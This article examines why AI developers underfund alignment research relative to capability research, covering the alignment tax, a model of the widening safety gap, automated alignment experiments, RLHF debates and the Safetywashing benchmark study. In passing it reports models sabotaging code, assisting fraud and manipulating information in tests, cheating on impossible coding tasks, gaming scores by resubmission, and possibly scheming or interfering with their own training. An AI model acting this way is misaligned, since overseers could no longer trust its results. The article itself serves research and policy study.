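# The race between AI capability research and alignment research, and ways to make developers pay for safety

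## Capability research, alignment research and who pays for each

AI companies do two broad kinds of research. Capability research makes AI systems able to do more, work faster or cost less. Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. Companies spend far less on alignment research, which mostly benefits people who pay them nothing for it, whereas they can sell a capability gain within months. Many researchers, and some of the companies, fear that AI systems are becoming more powerful faster than people are learning to control them. Economists, lawyers and AI researchers have proposed several ways to make developers pay for more alignment research, including spending quotas, levies, subsidies and liability for damage.

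### What the terms cover

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) calls a system aligned when it is trying to behave as some person intends, and for simplicity takes that person to be the developer. An aligned system can still make mistakes because it lacks the ability to do better. The paper calls a system safe to the extent that it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harm, which depends partly on who uses the system and for what. Alignment can make a system safer, but a developer with bad intentions could use the same techniques to build something more dangerous.

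Anwar and colleagues exclude deliberate harm from their definition. Safety research in the wider sense also addresses deliberate harm. It covers alignment research and work on misuse, monitoring, security and evaluation (testing what a system can do and how it behaves).

Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, was doing both capability and alignment research in 2026. It was using its AI systems to speed up research on their successors. Mowshowitz (2026) sees this as the core of the company's business plan in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus it filed that October for its initial public offering. In its alignment research, Anthropic ran controlled tests in which advanced AI systems sabotaged code, assisted with fraud and manipulated information, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, a news report on the filing.

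Preventing misuse takes different work from alignment, because a misused model does what its user intends. A thief, for example, might ask a model for a way into a bank's network and get one. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote that the company's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models pose very real risks to cybersecurity. Anthropic tries to keep out users who would misuse its models through guardrails and "trusted access" programmes, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

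### How frontier developers earn their money

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are frontier developers by any measure, and Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, are close behind. Google and Meta can pay for AI research with advertising revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic rely on customers and investors, and Anthropic's prospectus describes in some detail what its customers buy.

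Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by use. They are charged per token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. Anthropic calls this "pay-for-intelligence", and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* quotes the company as expecting such sales to remain the great bulk of its revenue. Individuals pay for subscriptions such as Pro and Max, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. The company also counts on individual users to bring Claude to work and press their employers to buy it, according to the filing as reported in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

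Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. In the first half of 2026 it was $16.3 billion, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Much of the growth came from existing customers. In an example from The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, a group of customers who spent $100 on Claude a year earlier would now be spending about $900.

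A more capable model quickly brings its developer more revenue. A customer's software reaches the model through a programming interface, and switching to a newer model or a rival's takes little work. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, noted in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written soon after the release of ChatGPT, that switching costs are particularly low for models sold this way. If a new model can finish tasks the old one failed at, the customer gives it more work. According to Daily Sabah, Anthropic's early focus on training its models to write code attracted a steady stream of business customers.

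Revenue growth can also slow when a developer's models fall behind its rivals'. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, after more than doubling in the previous quarter, according to the same figures. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to a decline in the quality of Anthropic's models relative to others, as people disliked several versions of Claude Opus and a rival model called Astra was impressive. He also mentions trouble over data retention with another Claude model and claims that use dips in the third quarter anyway, so model quality may not explain all of the slowdown. Still, the slowdown is consistent with customers noticing within a few months which model is better and spending accordingly.

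Anthropic has signed contracts for computing power that run for up to a decade, and many of them require it to pay whether or not it uses the capacity, Daily Sabah reports. Its legal form gives it some room to consider goals other than profit, but it still needs near-term revenue. As a public benefit corporation, it has to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

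An alignment result earns money far less directly. Suppose a team finds a reliable way to tell when a model is deceiving its supervisors. Customers would get a somewhat more trustworthy product, and some would pay extra for it, though most could not tell the difference. A buyer can test a model's coding skill in an afternoon, but no ordinary customer can check a claim that the model will not do something disastrous once in ten million uses. The largest benefit, a lower chance of a serious catastrophe, would reach everybody, including people the team cannot charge, such as rival companies' customers and those who have never used an AI system.

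### Public goods, free riding and externalities

Economists call something a public good if one person can use it without leaving less for others and nobody can withhold it from people who do not pay. Street lighting is the usual example. A published alignment method comes close, since ten companies can use it as easily as one. Its discoverers could keep the method secret, but they could not confine the resulting safety to their own customers. Leike argued that researchers should share progress on alignment freely, because everyone gains when AI is better aligned. However, sharing also gives away any advantage the discoverers might have sold.

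Free riding means enjoying a good while leaving others to pay for it. For example, ten households share a building with a leaking roof. A repair would cost $1,000 and be worth $300 to each household, or $3,000 in total. But no household will pay $1,000 for a benefit of $300, and each has reason to wait for the others to pay, so the roof goes unrepaired until someone collects money from all of them. AI developers face the same problem when an alignment method would be worth its cost to them as a group, but would cost any one of them more than it would gain.

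An externality is an effect on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. For example, a gardener who burns his leaves avoids a trip to the dump, but his neighbours have to breathe the smoke. AI data centres use so much electricity that they may raise its price for other people. Amodei thinks AI companies should absorb such increases, and Anthropic has pledged to do so, which would make the company that caused the increase pay for it.

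Nobody has found such a simple arrangement for the larger dangers. Hindustan Times quotes Anthropic telling prospective shareholders that AI systems pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people misuse them or let them operate with a high degree of autonomy. A catastrophe would also hurt the company's owners and staff, which gives them some reason to prevent one, but they are a tiny fraction of the people at risk. The danger to everyone else is a hazard externality, which the developer leaves out of its decisions, much as a speeding driver endangers pedestrians but thinks mostly of himself. Amodei compares AI with cars, aircraft and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if they are badly designed.

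Capability research also benefits outsiders, for instance by helping to find new medicines, so this argument doesn't prove that the world has too much of it. It shows only that the price of a token includes no charge for the danger a model creates for bystanders, and no reward for reducing that danger.

### The alignment tax

People in the field use the term "alignment tax" for any extra expense, delay or loss of performance that comes from building an AI system safely rather than not. Similarly, a bus company that limits its drivers' hours has to hire more drivers and may run fewer buses. *pop culture alignment research and taxes* traces the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, and credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with making the term popular. The essay also explains why developers are reluctant to take precautions. Before anything has gone wrong,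 the danger that a faster rival will get there first is vivid, and the precautions may prove unnecessary.

Leike split the tax into lost performance, development cost and delay. He suggested measuring lost performance by the extra computing needed to make up for it. If an aligned model has to answer every question twice and keep the better answer to match an unaligned one, it uses twice the computing, so the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts on one task in ten and a single attempt on the rest, the tax is 30%. (Leike gives 40% because here he counts all four attempts, not just the three extra ones.) The tax can be negative, since alignment training sometimes raises a model's test scores.

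Development cost includes researchers' time, computing and payments to the people who rate a model's answers. Leike roughly guessed that this cost for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, was 5 to 20% of the cost of developing GPT-3. The delay for GPT-3 was about nine months, and by the time he wrote, OpenAI could do the same work in three months by reusing data and code. He warned against assuming that this saving would continue, because at some point the same techniques stop working on more capable models and developers need new ones. Anthropic also recently delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, The Indian Express reports.

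Leike's numbers come from much simpler systems than those now on sale, and measurement has not become much more consistent since. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, knew of no earlier mathematical definition of the term, though researchers use it constantly. Young also noted that the performance loss varies by task.

How much alignment tax a developer can bear depends on how it will use the model. Leike thought that even a 10% loss of performance might be prohibitive where customers can easily leave. That concern doesn't apply to a model that does alignment research inside the company, because it has no customers. If such research would normally cost 1% as much as developing the next model, a 1,000% tax would raise that to only 11%.

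According to the EA Forum's short reference entry *alignment tax*, Christiano distinguished two ways of dealing with the alignment tax. One is to get developers to pay it, by persuading them individually or helping groups of them coordinate. The other is to do research that reduces it.

### Protective technology first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that societies should try to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. He called this differential technological development. For instance, research on vaccines should stay ahead of new biological weapons. He doubted that anyone could stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but concluded that people could influence how fast technologies arrive and perhaps in what order. He thought superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability,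 was worth having early because it could help against other threats, though he added that it had dangers of its own. In a 2014 book he applied the idea to the governance of AI.

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its growing use of AI in its own research may advance its models' capabilities faster than it can develop matching safety measures, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. The capability frontier is the capability level of the most advanced system in existence. The safety threshold is the highest capability level that developers can handle safely with existing safety knowledge, and the gap is how far the frontier exceeds that threshold. Why does the gap persist, even if developers adopt each safety advance as soon as it appears? And what could make the companies that profit from capability pay to close it?

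## Why adopting safety advances quickly does not close the gap

Developers could adopt every safety advance on the day it appeared and still fall further behind if capability grows faster than safety knowledge. Quick adoption removes a delay but doesn't change the speed of either kind of research, and over several years the difference in speed matters more than the delay.

Suppose capability grows by *a* units a year and safety knowledge by *g* units a year, where one unit of safety knowledge is enough to handle one more unit of capability safely. The adoption lag, meaning the time between a safety advance and developers' use of it, is *L* years. After *t* years the capability frontier has risen by *at*. Safety knowledge has risen by *gt*, but developers are still using the methods of *L* years earlier, so the level they can handle in practice has risen only by *g*(*t* − *L*). Subtracting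 one from the other gives the gap:

gap after *t* years = starting gap + (*a* − *g*)*t* + *gL*

The starting gap is the initial distance between the frontier and what safety knowledge could handle, not counting the adoption lag *L*. Instant adoption reduces *L* to zero, which shrinks the total gap once by *gL*, but the gap still widens by *a* − *g* every year.

For example, let *a* be 1, *g* be 0.6 and *L* be one year, with no starting gap. After five years, the difference in speed has added 2.0 units to the gap and the lag has added 0.6, for a total of 2.6. With instant adoption, the gap is 2.0 after five years and reaches 2.6 after six and a half, a delay of a year and a half. If *a* doubles to 2, the gap widens by 1.4 units a year, and instant adoption still reduces it by only 0.6. The delay is then 0.6 ÷ 1.4 years, or about five months.

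| Capability growth (*a*) | Safety growth (*g*) | Lag (*L*) | Gap after 5 years | Gap after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1 year | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 0.6 | none | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 year | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1 year | 7.6 | 14.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | none | 7.0 | 14.0 |

Raising *g* from 0.6 to 0.8 does more than abolishing the lag, even though developers remain a year behind.

These units are illustrative. Nobody has a scale that fits both capability and safety knowledge, and real progress isn't linear. The argument also depends on capability growing faster than safety knowledge, which the formula assumes and can't show. If the two grew at the same rate, the gap in the example would stay at 0.6, and instant adoption would close it. If safety knowledge grew faster, the gap would eventually close by itself, and quick adoption would close it sooner.

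### Slowing the frontier

Holding back the frontier also narrows the gap. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes about alignment in his own name, lists three factors in developing advanced AI safely: safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint. Safety progress raises the safety threshold. Risk evaluation shows how dangerous a system is, and therefore how close the frontier is to the threshold. Capability restraint keeps the frontier from passing it.

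Carlsmith argues for restraint because safety progress takes time. At each stage of development, people need enough time to make sure that the next generation of systems won't destroy humanity. He wants AI systems to do much of the alignment research, because human researchers are scarce and slow, but he points out that how much time those systems have still matters.

A company ahead of its rivals can slow down on its own and spend the extra time on safety, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". It gets only as much time as its lead allows. It can also stop competing and publish safety research for everyone, but the companies that stay in the race will go on creating the danger.

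Anthropic tried a modest version in November 2026, when Amodei announced that it would delay the first stage of training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the company's security, according to WPXI. He called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the example above, stopping the whole frontier for six weeks would make the gap about 0.12 units smaller, and a delay at one company would do less if others moved ahead. Like instant adoption, a single delay reduces the gap once, and only a lasting reduction in *a* makes it widen more slowly.

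Carlsmith has reservations about an international agreement to slow down, because it could concentrate power in a few hands or let authoritarian governments gain ground. He also rejects the idea that people worried about AI should abandon technical safety work and campaign only for a slowdown.

Some politicians and company leaders want their country to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that such a race involves giving up some safety for a competitive advantage, and that it would make technical safety research less likely to succeed.

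Measuring safety progress per unit of capability instead of per year makes the danger clearer. If *a* is 1 and *g* is 0.6, researchers gain 0.6 units of safety knowledge for each unit that the frontier advances. If *a* rises to 2, they gain only 0.3 because they have half as long, so developers reach the same dangerous capability with half as much safety work done.

This assumes that the pace of safety research doesn't depend on the pace of capability research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who argue against racing, describe the opposing view that alignment research may depend on frontier progress. Researchers need powerful models to study, because results from weak models often don't carry over to strong ones, and powerful models can also do alignment research. On this view, slowing capability research would also slow alignment research, so it would gain little.

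The disagreement is over how much of *g* depends on *a*. Suppose half of the 0.6 comes from having better models and doubles when *a* doubles, while the other half takes the same calendar time however capable the models are. Doubling *a* then raises *g* to 0.9. Researchers gain 0.45 units of safety knowledge for each unit of capability, which is more than the 0.3 they would gain if *g* stayed fixed but less than the original 0.6. Racing avoids lowering this ratio only if all safety progress speeds up in proportion to capability. Anyone who wants to slow down for the sake of research has to believe that a good part of safety progress doesn't speed up this much.

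### What changes the two rates

New capabilities give AI systems new ways to fail. For example, an agent with access to a company's files can delete them, which a model that only answers questions can't do. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Britain's AI Security Institute, argues that more capable systems have more strategies for misbehaving. Researchers therefore have more to test for, and each problem is harder to find and prevent. A sufficiently advanced model might even interfere with its own training.

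Existing methods can also stop working, as Leike had already warned when he wrote about the costs of InstructGPT. Developers have long trained models on people's ratings of their answers, but ratings help only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. Most people can judge a holiday itinerary fairly well, but few can judge a long proof or a program of 50,000 lines. In the formula, *g* is what remains after subtracting such losses. If researchers learn enough in a year to handle 0.8 more units of capability, but old methods stop working for 0.2, the threshold rises by 0.6.

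AI has begun to speed up AI research. Anthropic routinely asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its software. People were still better than Claude at choosing which problems to work on, though the company saw signs that Claude's judgement was improving.

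In November METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gave a much broader estimate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to data on training, computing and unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

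The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it was very unsure of that number. Most of the help came from models assisting human researchers rather than working alone.

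METR cautioned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. But progress could accelerate further as AI takes over more research tasks. Anthropic's employees guessed in informal polls that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up one person's work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

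The result also depends on unreleased models. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7, and METR got a higher figure by including unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump with Mythos and no other change in pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule out that interpretation.

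Outsiders can't check much of this. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could accelerate other developers. In a reply quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. METR takes no payment from developers for its work, though they give it access to their models.

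METR also examined Anthropic's August risk report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought that they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research and that the public report understated how much research was accelerating. Capability restraint is difficult to time if a developer can misjudge its own speed. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR study of publicly available models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

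METR's central estimate resembles the example in which *a* doubles from 1 to 2, but it covers one company and does not measure *g*. If safety research has accelerated even more, the gap could be shrinking.

### Evidence that alignment can keep up

The computer scientist Boaz Barak is fairly hopeful in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory whose graphs show his intuitions rather than measured data. He observes that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written rules. Developers have continued to improve alignment even after models became too capable for people to supervise reliably at scale.

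Barak thinks this has been possible because models don't yet scheme much (covertly pursue their own goals) or collude much with one another, so developers can use some models to monitor others. If this continues, safety methods could keep working even after models become more capable than their human supervisors. He considers the low level of scheming and collusion perhaps the best news on AI safety so far, but warns that if models did scheme, even measuring alignment might become hard.

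Barak's evidence counts against the claim that alignment is standing still, but he does not say it is improving fast enough, and he too wants to speed it up. The stakes rise as companies give models more important work, and he thinks reliability has not risen to match. Models still give dishonest answers, exploit flaws in the tests that score them and can be deliberately misled.

Automated alignment research could do that. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on the open problem of how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured the difference between the weak model's performance on its own and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers, then scored each method by how much of that difference it recovered. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in a week. The agents recovered 97% after a combined 800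 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and decided how to score it, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized commercial models.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested the idea more widely in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, published in August 2026 with Anthropic's involvement. They chose ten known failures, including deception, flattery, leaking private information and obeying harmful instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, they picked a small model and had five Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to retrain it. The agents read earlier research, proposed a method, tested it and shared the results. Each trial could use one graphics processor for about half an hour, and the search lasted at most 48 hours.

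The agents tried to improve scores on three to five tests of the failure. For each test, Chen and colleagues measured the fraction of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score that the new method closed. Raising a score from 60% to 80%, for example, closed half the gap. They combined these fractions using a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one test got zero overall. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

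An agent might still have learned to pass those tests without fixing the underlying behaviour, so the researchers kept another test hidden. The highest-scoring method beat the original model on this hidden test for all ten failures. The method they selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and it reduced bad behaviour in almost all the longer, simulated conversations they tested.

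For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents found a better method for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For three of them, no human proposal improved the scores without reducing general ability. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher. But the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents could pick the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which may have done well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct contest. They propose that people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods and people refine those methods.

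They also asked a weaker model to help align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to find training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had already received some alignment training. Trained on Sonnet's best solution of around 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes each generation of AI can help align the next, though the audit covered only those ten failures.

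### What automation would have to achieve

The benefit of faster safety research depends on how much capability research speeds up too. Suppose AI doubles the speed of both. In the original example, *a* becomes 2 and *g* becomes 1.2, so the gap widens by 0.8 units a year instead of 0.4. Developers have done as much safety research as before by the time they reach any given capability level, but they reach it in half the time. A one-year adoption lag now adds 1.2 units to the gap instead of 0.6, because twice as much research goes unused.

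Safety research has to speed up by more than capability research to improve on the old ratio. When *a* is 2, *g* would also have to reach 2, more than three times its original speed, to stop the gap from widening. Chen and colleagues' results don't show whether that has happened. An agent can beat a person's idea in six hours without speeding up the whole field of alignment by the same ratio. Similarly, Anthropic employees claimed to be working 12 times as fast when the company's progress had roughly doubled.

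There are reasons to hope for a large speedup. Each attempt in the experiments took half an hour on one processor, so a developer could run thousands without delaying its main training runs. Alignment might also catch up if shortages of computing power held back capability research first. But METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to capability progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that forecast.

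Alignment research also gets less reliable feedback. A capability team can train a model, see whether it solves more problems and try again. Alignment researchers can't safely put a powerful model in a position to cause a disaster to see what it does, so they rely on substitutes such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people have to use judgement to decide what those results imply about a more powerful model, and that this judgement is systematically flawed. The tasks in Chen and colleagues' study avoided most of this difficulty because good tests for them already existed.

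Even agents that are not trying to sabotage the research could make the problem worse. Developers train them to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones people don't notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would make, which reviewers don't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time when given impossible coding tasks. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of those 39, the agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance, and none of the methods the paper reported came from cheating. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to hide the cheating.

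More research doesn't necessarily mean stronger evidence. Suppose five safety tests would each miss a dangerous model one time in five. If their errors are independent, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 times. But if copies of one model designed all the tests and the tests share a blind spot, they could all miss it one time in five. A developer that wrongly assumes the errors are independent would be far too confident. In many sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but here a developer might discover them only after releasing the model.

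Chen and colleagues think alignment may improve more slowly than capability. Some failures don't yet have tests, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models to seem worth testing. Others may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so researchers could need many long runs to observe them even once. The half-hour experiments that made the study so productive would be useless for studying these late failures. Barak, too, expects AI to help with alignment research, but he doesn't expect it to solve the problem on its own. He adds that developers can't wait for that help, because they will be using AI for riskier work in the meantime, including capability research.

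The hopeful case therefore holds only if automation helps safety research more than capability research, including on important problems that lack good tests. The pessimistic case depends on these difficulties persisting even with much better AI researchers. The two rates of progress also affect each other, because some safety work makes models more capable and developers with better safety methods may feel able to move faster.

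Developers also decide what their AI research agents work on. If a company gives 5% of its computing power to alignment and 95% to capability, better agents make both efforts more productive without changing the split. That might be enough if the agents improve at least as fast as alignment problems get harder. Otherwise the company would have to move agents and computing power from capability to alignment, when each agent could do more than ever to keep the company ahead of its rivals.

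## Safety research that also improves the product

Customers pay for some safety research without thinking of it as safety. A lawyer who asks a model for a one-page summary of a contract wants one page and no invented clauses, so a developer can charge for models that follow instructions and get facts right. Developers earn almost nothing from other safety research, such as detecting hidden goals in a model or planning what a company should do when it loses control of an AI system.

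Much safety research falls between these extremes. Stopping a model from explaining how to make nerve gas protects the public and spares the developer a scandal. How much the developer benefits matters to funders of safety research, because developers will usually pay for the profitable part themselves.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began as alignment research and became a standard part of building a chatbot. A language model first learns to continue text, much of it from the internet. If someone types "What is the capital of Peru?", the model may continue with more quiz questions, because such lists are common online. RLHF makes the model much more likely to answer "Lima".

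In the usual version, people write good answers to sample requests and the model trains on them. The model then produces several answers to each of many new requests, and people rank them. A second model, the reward model, learns from the rankings to predict how much people would like any answer, and it can score far more answers than people could. Finally, the first model writes many more answers, and training adjusts it to produce the kind that the reward model scores highly.

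Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, explained why in a January 2023 post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to train a model to act in ways that people judged good. He expected that simple versions could fail, because people can't always evaluate consequences and a model might behave well until it was able to do serious harm. He wanted to work on remedies, such as having AI systems help people judge. But most researchers he talked to thought training on human judgements was too expensive to be practical, so they weren't interested in its deeper problems. He saw getting RLHF to work as a way to change their minds.

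His team's methods led to InstructGPT and then to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January.

### The dispute over its effects

In a reply to Christiano's post, the critic Oliver Habryka said that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capability research as $10 billion of extra investment, by raising OpenAI's valuation and starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft. In his view, alignment researchers had removed the main obstacle to selling language models.

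Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He expected that training on good example conversations, without reinforcement learning, would have had a very similar effect. OpenAI had already sold a model trained roughly this way, and he had seen comparisons where its RLHF successor was only modestly better. Others pointed out that the two models might also have differed in their training data.

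Critics soon drew another argument from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney. One commenter on the post called Sydney "economically unviable" and took this as evidence that the alternatives to RLHF were no substitute, but this argument relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

Christiano and Habryka disagreed less once they compared numbers. Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would be 2 to 5% of it. Christiano accepted an increase of that size and guessed that powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later if ChatGPT had not been released. Habryka thought the extra money would speed up AGI perhaps three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards that goal. In a footnote added later, Christiano guessed that his own work in those years had brought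 powerful AI forward by a few days.

Christiano also doubted that the world would have gone without RLHF for long. He was confident that John Schulman's team, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would have developed it or something equally good. Another commenter objected that if others would have done the same work anyway, Christiano's contribution had done little good either. Christiano replied that doing something sooner still matters. But timing matters for the harm as well as the benefit, so the remaining question is whether alignment researchers learned enough from having RLHF early to justify the faster race.

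Christiano believes they did. More ambitious alignment methods use many of the same components as RLHF, and researchers can learn more from a working system's failures than from predictions about them. He also thinks that avoiding RLHF would only have postponed some of the progress, since people would have underestimated AI for longer and then invested more hurriedly. But he concedes that if training on human judgements could never work for powerful systems, most of these benefits would disappear.

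In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks the main danger of superintelligence is the power it gives people, including the power to make terrible weapons. Even if RLHF worked perfectly, an obedient system could still help someone engineer a pathogen. Nielsen therefore worries that the market supplies the kind of alignment that makes AI controllable, and that this speeds up commercial and military development.

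All estimates of RLHF's effect are guesses, because nobody can know what would have happened since 2017 without it. But the case for outside funding is much weaker now than in 2017, because developers know that RLHF works and have strong reasons to improve it. Christiano himself warned against treating progress on RLHF as progress on alignment, and wanted researchers to show that their work addressed an important failure.

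### Which safety scores rise with capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to check such claims with data. The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety progress. For instance, a developer might train a larger model, find that it does better on a test of truthfulness and announce that it is safer, without having done anything specifically to improve safety.

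The researchers first needed a single measure of capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark so that its scores had an average of 0 and a variance of 1, which stopped benchmarks with widely spread scores from dominating. Then they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that differs most from model to model:

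capability score = *w*₁ × (score on benchmark 1) + … + *w*₁₂ × (score on benchmark 12)

The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always spread the models' scores further apart. This single score captured about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the stronger models, scored 4.85, while the small Llama-2 7B scored −1.86.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by their scores on each safety benchmark, counting a higher score as safer. They compared the two rankings using the Spearman correlation, which is 100% if the order is the same, −100% if it is reversed and around zero if the rankings are unrelated. They called anything below 40% low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

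| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that an AI judge rates highly | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Gives answers that users prefer | 62.1% |
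| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids American stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to get around its safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harming others in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

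Around half of the safety benchmarks in the study closely tracked capability. They include Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, which reward answers that people tend to like, much as RLHF does. On some other benchmarks, more capable models scored worse because they flattered users more or knew more that could help someone make a weapon. A developer could therefore truthfully report better safety scores for a model that was more dangerous in other ways.

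Small differences in what a test measures can greatly change the result. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it claims 70% confidence. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy because it also improves when a model is right more often. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1%. BBQ, a test of social bias, had a correlation of −37.3% on questions without enough information to answer, but 76.8% on questions that contained the answer. The second set mostly tests reading, yet Ren and colleagues found Google DeepMind using it as a safety measure.

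A property can be important even if it correlates strongly with general capability. Truthful AI would be valuable, but if truthfulness improves as models grow, developers will get much of it without trying. A low correlation isn't enough to show that a benchmark is good, since random scores would also have a correlation near zero.

The study is less convincing on scalable oversight, which means helping people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Researchers often use GPQA and QuALITY in oversight experiments, and Ren and colleagues conclude that much oversight research is repackaged capability work. But a model's own GPQA score shows how much science it knows, while an oversight experiment can measure whether a non-expert, with help, can tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. The study also left out research areas without well-established benchmarks, such as detecting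 behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden in a model, so its results are weak evidence about some of the work that customers are least likely to buy.

### What later studies found

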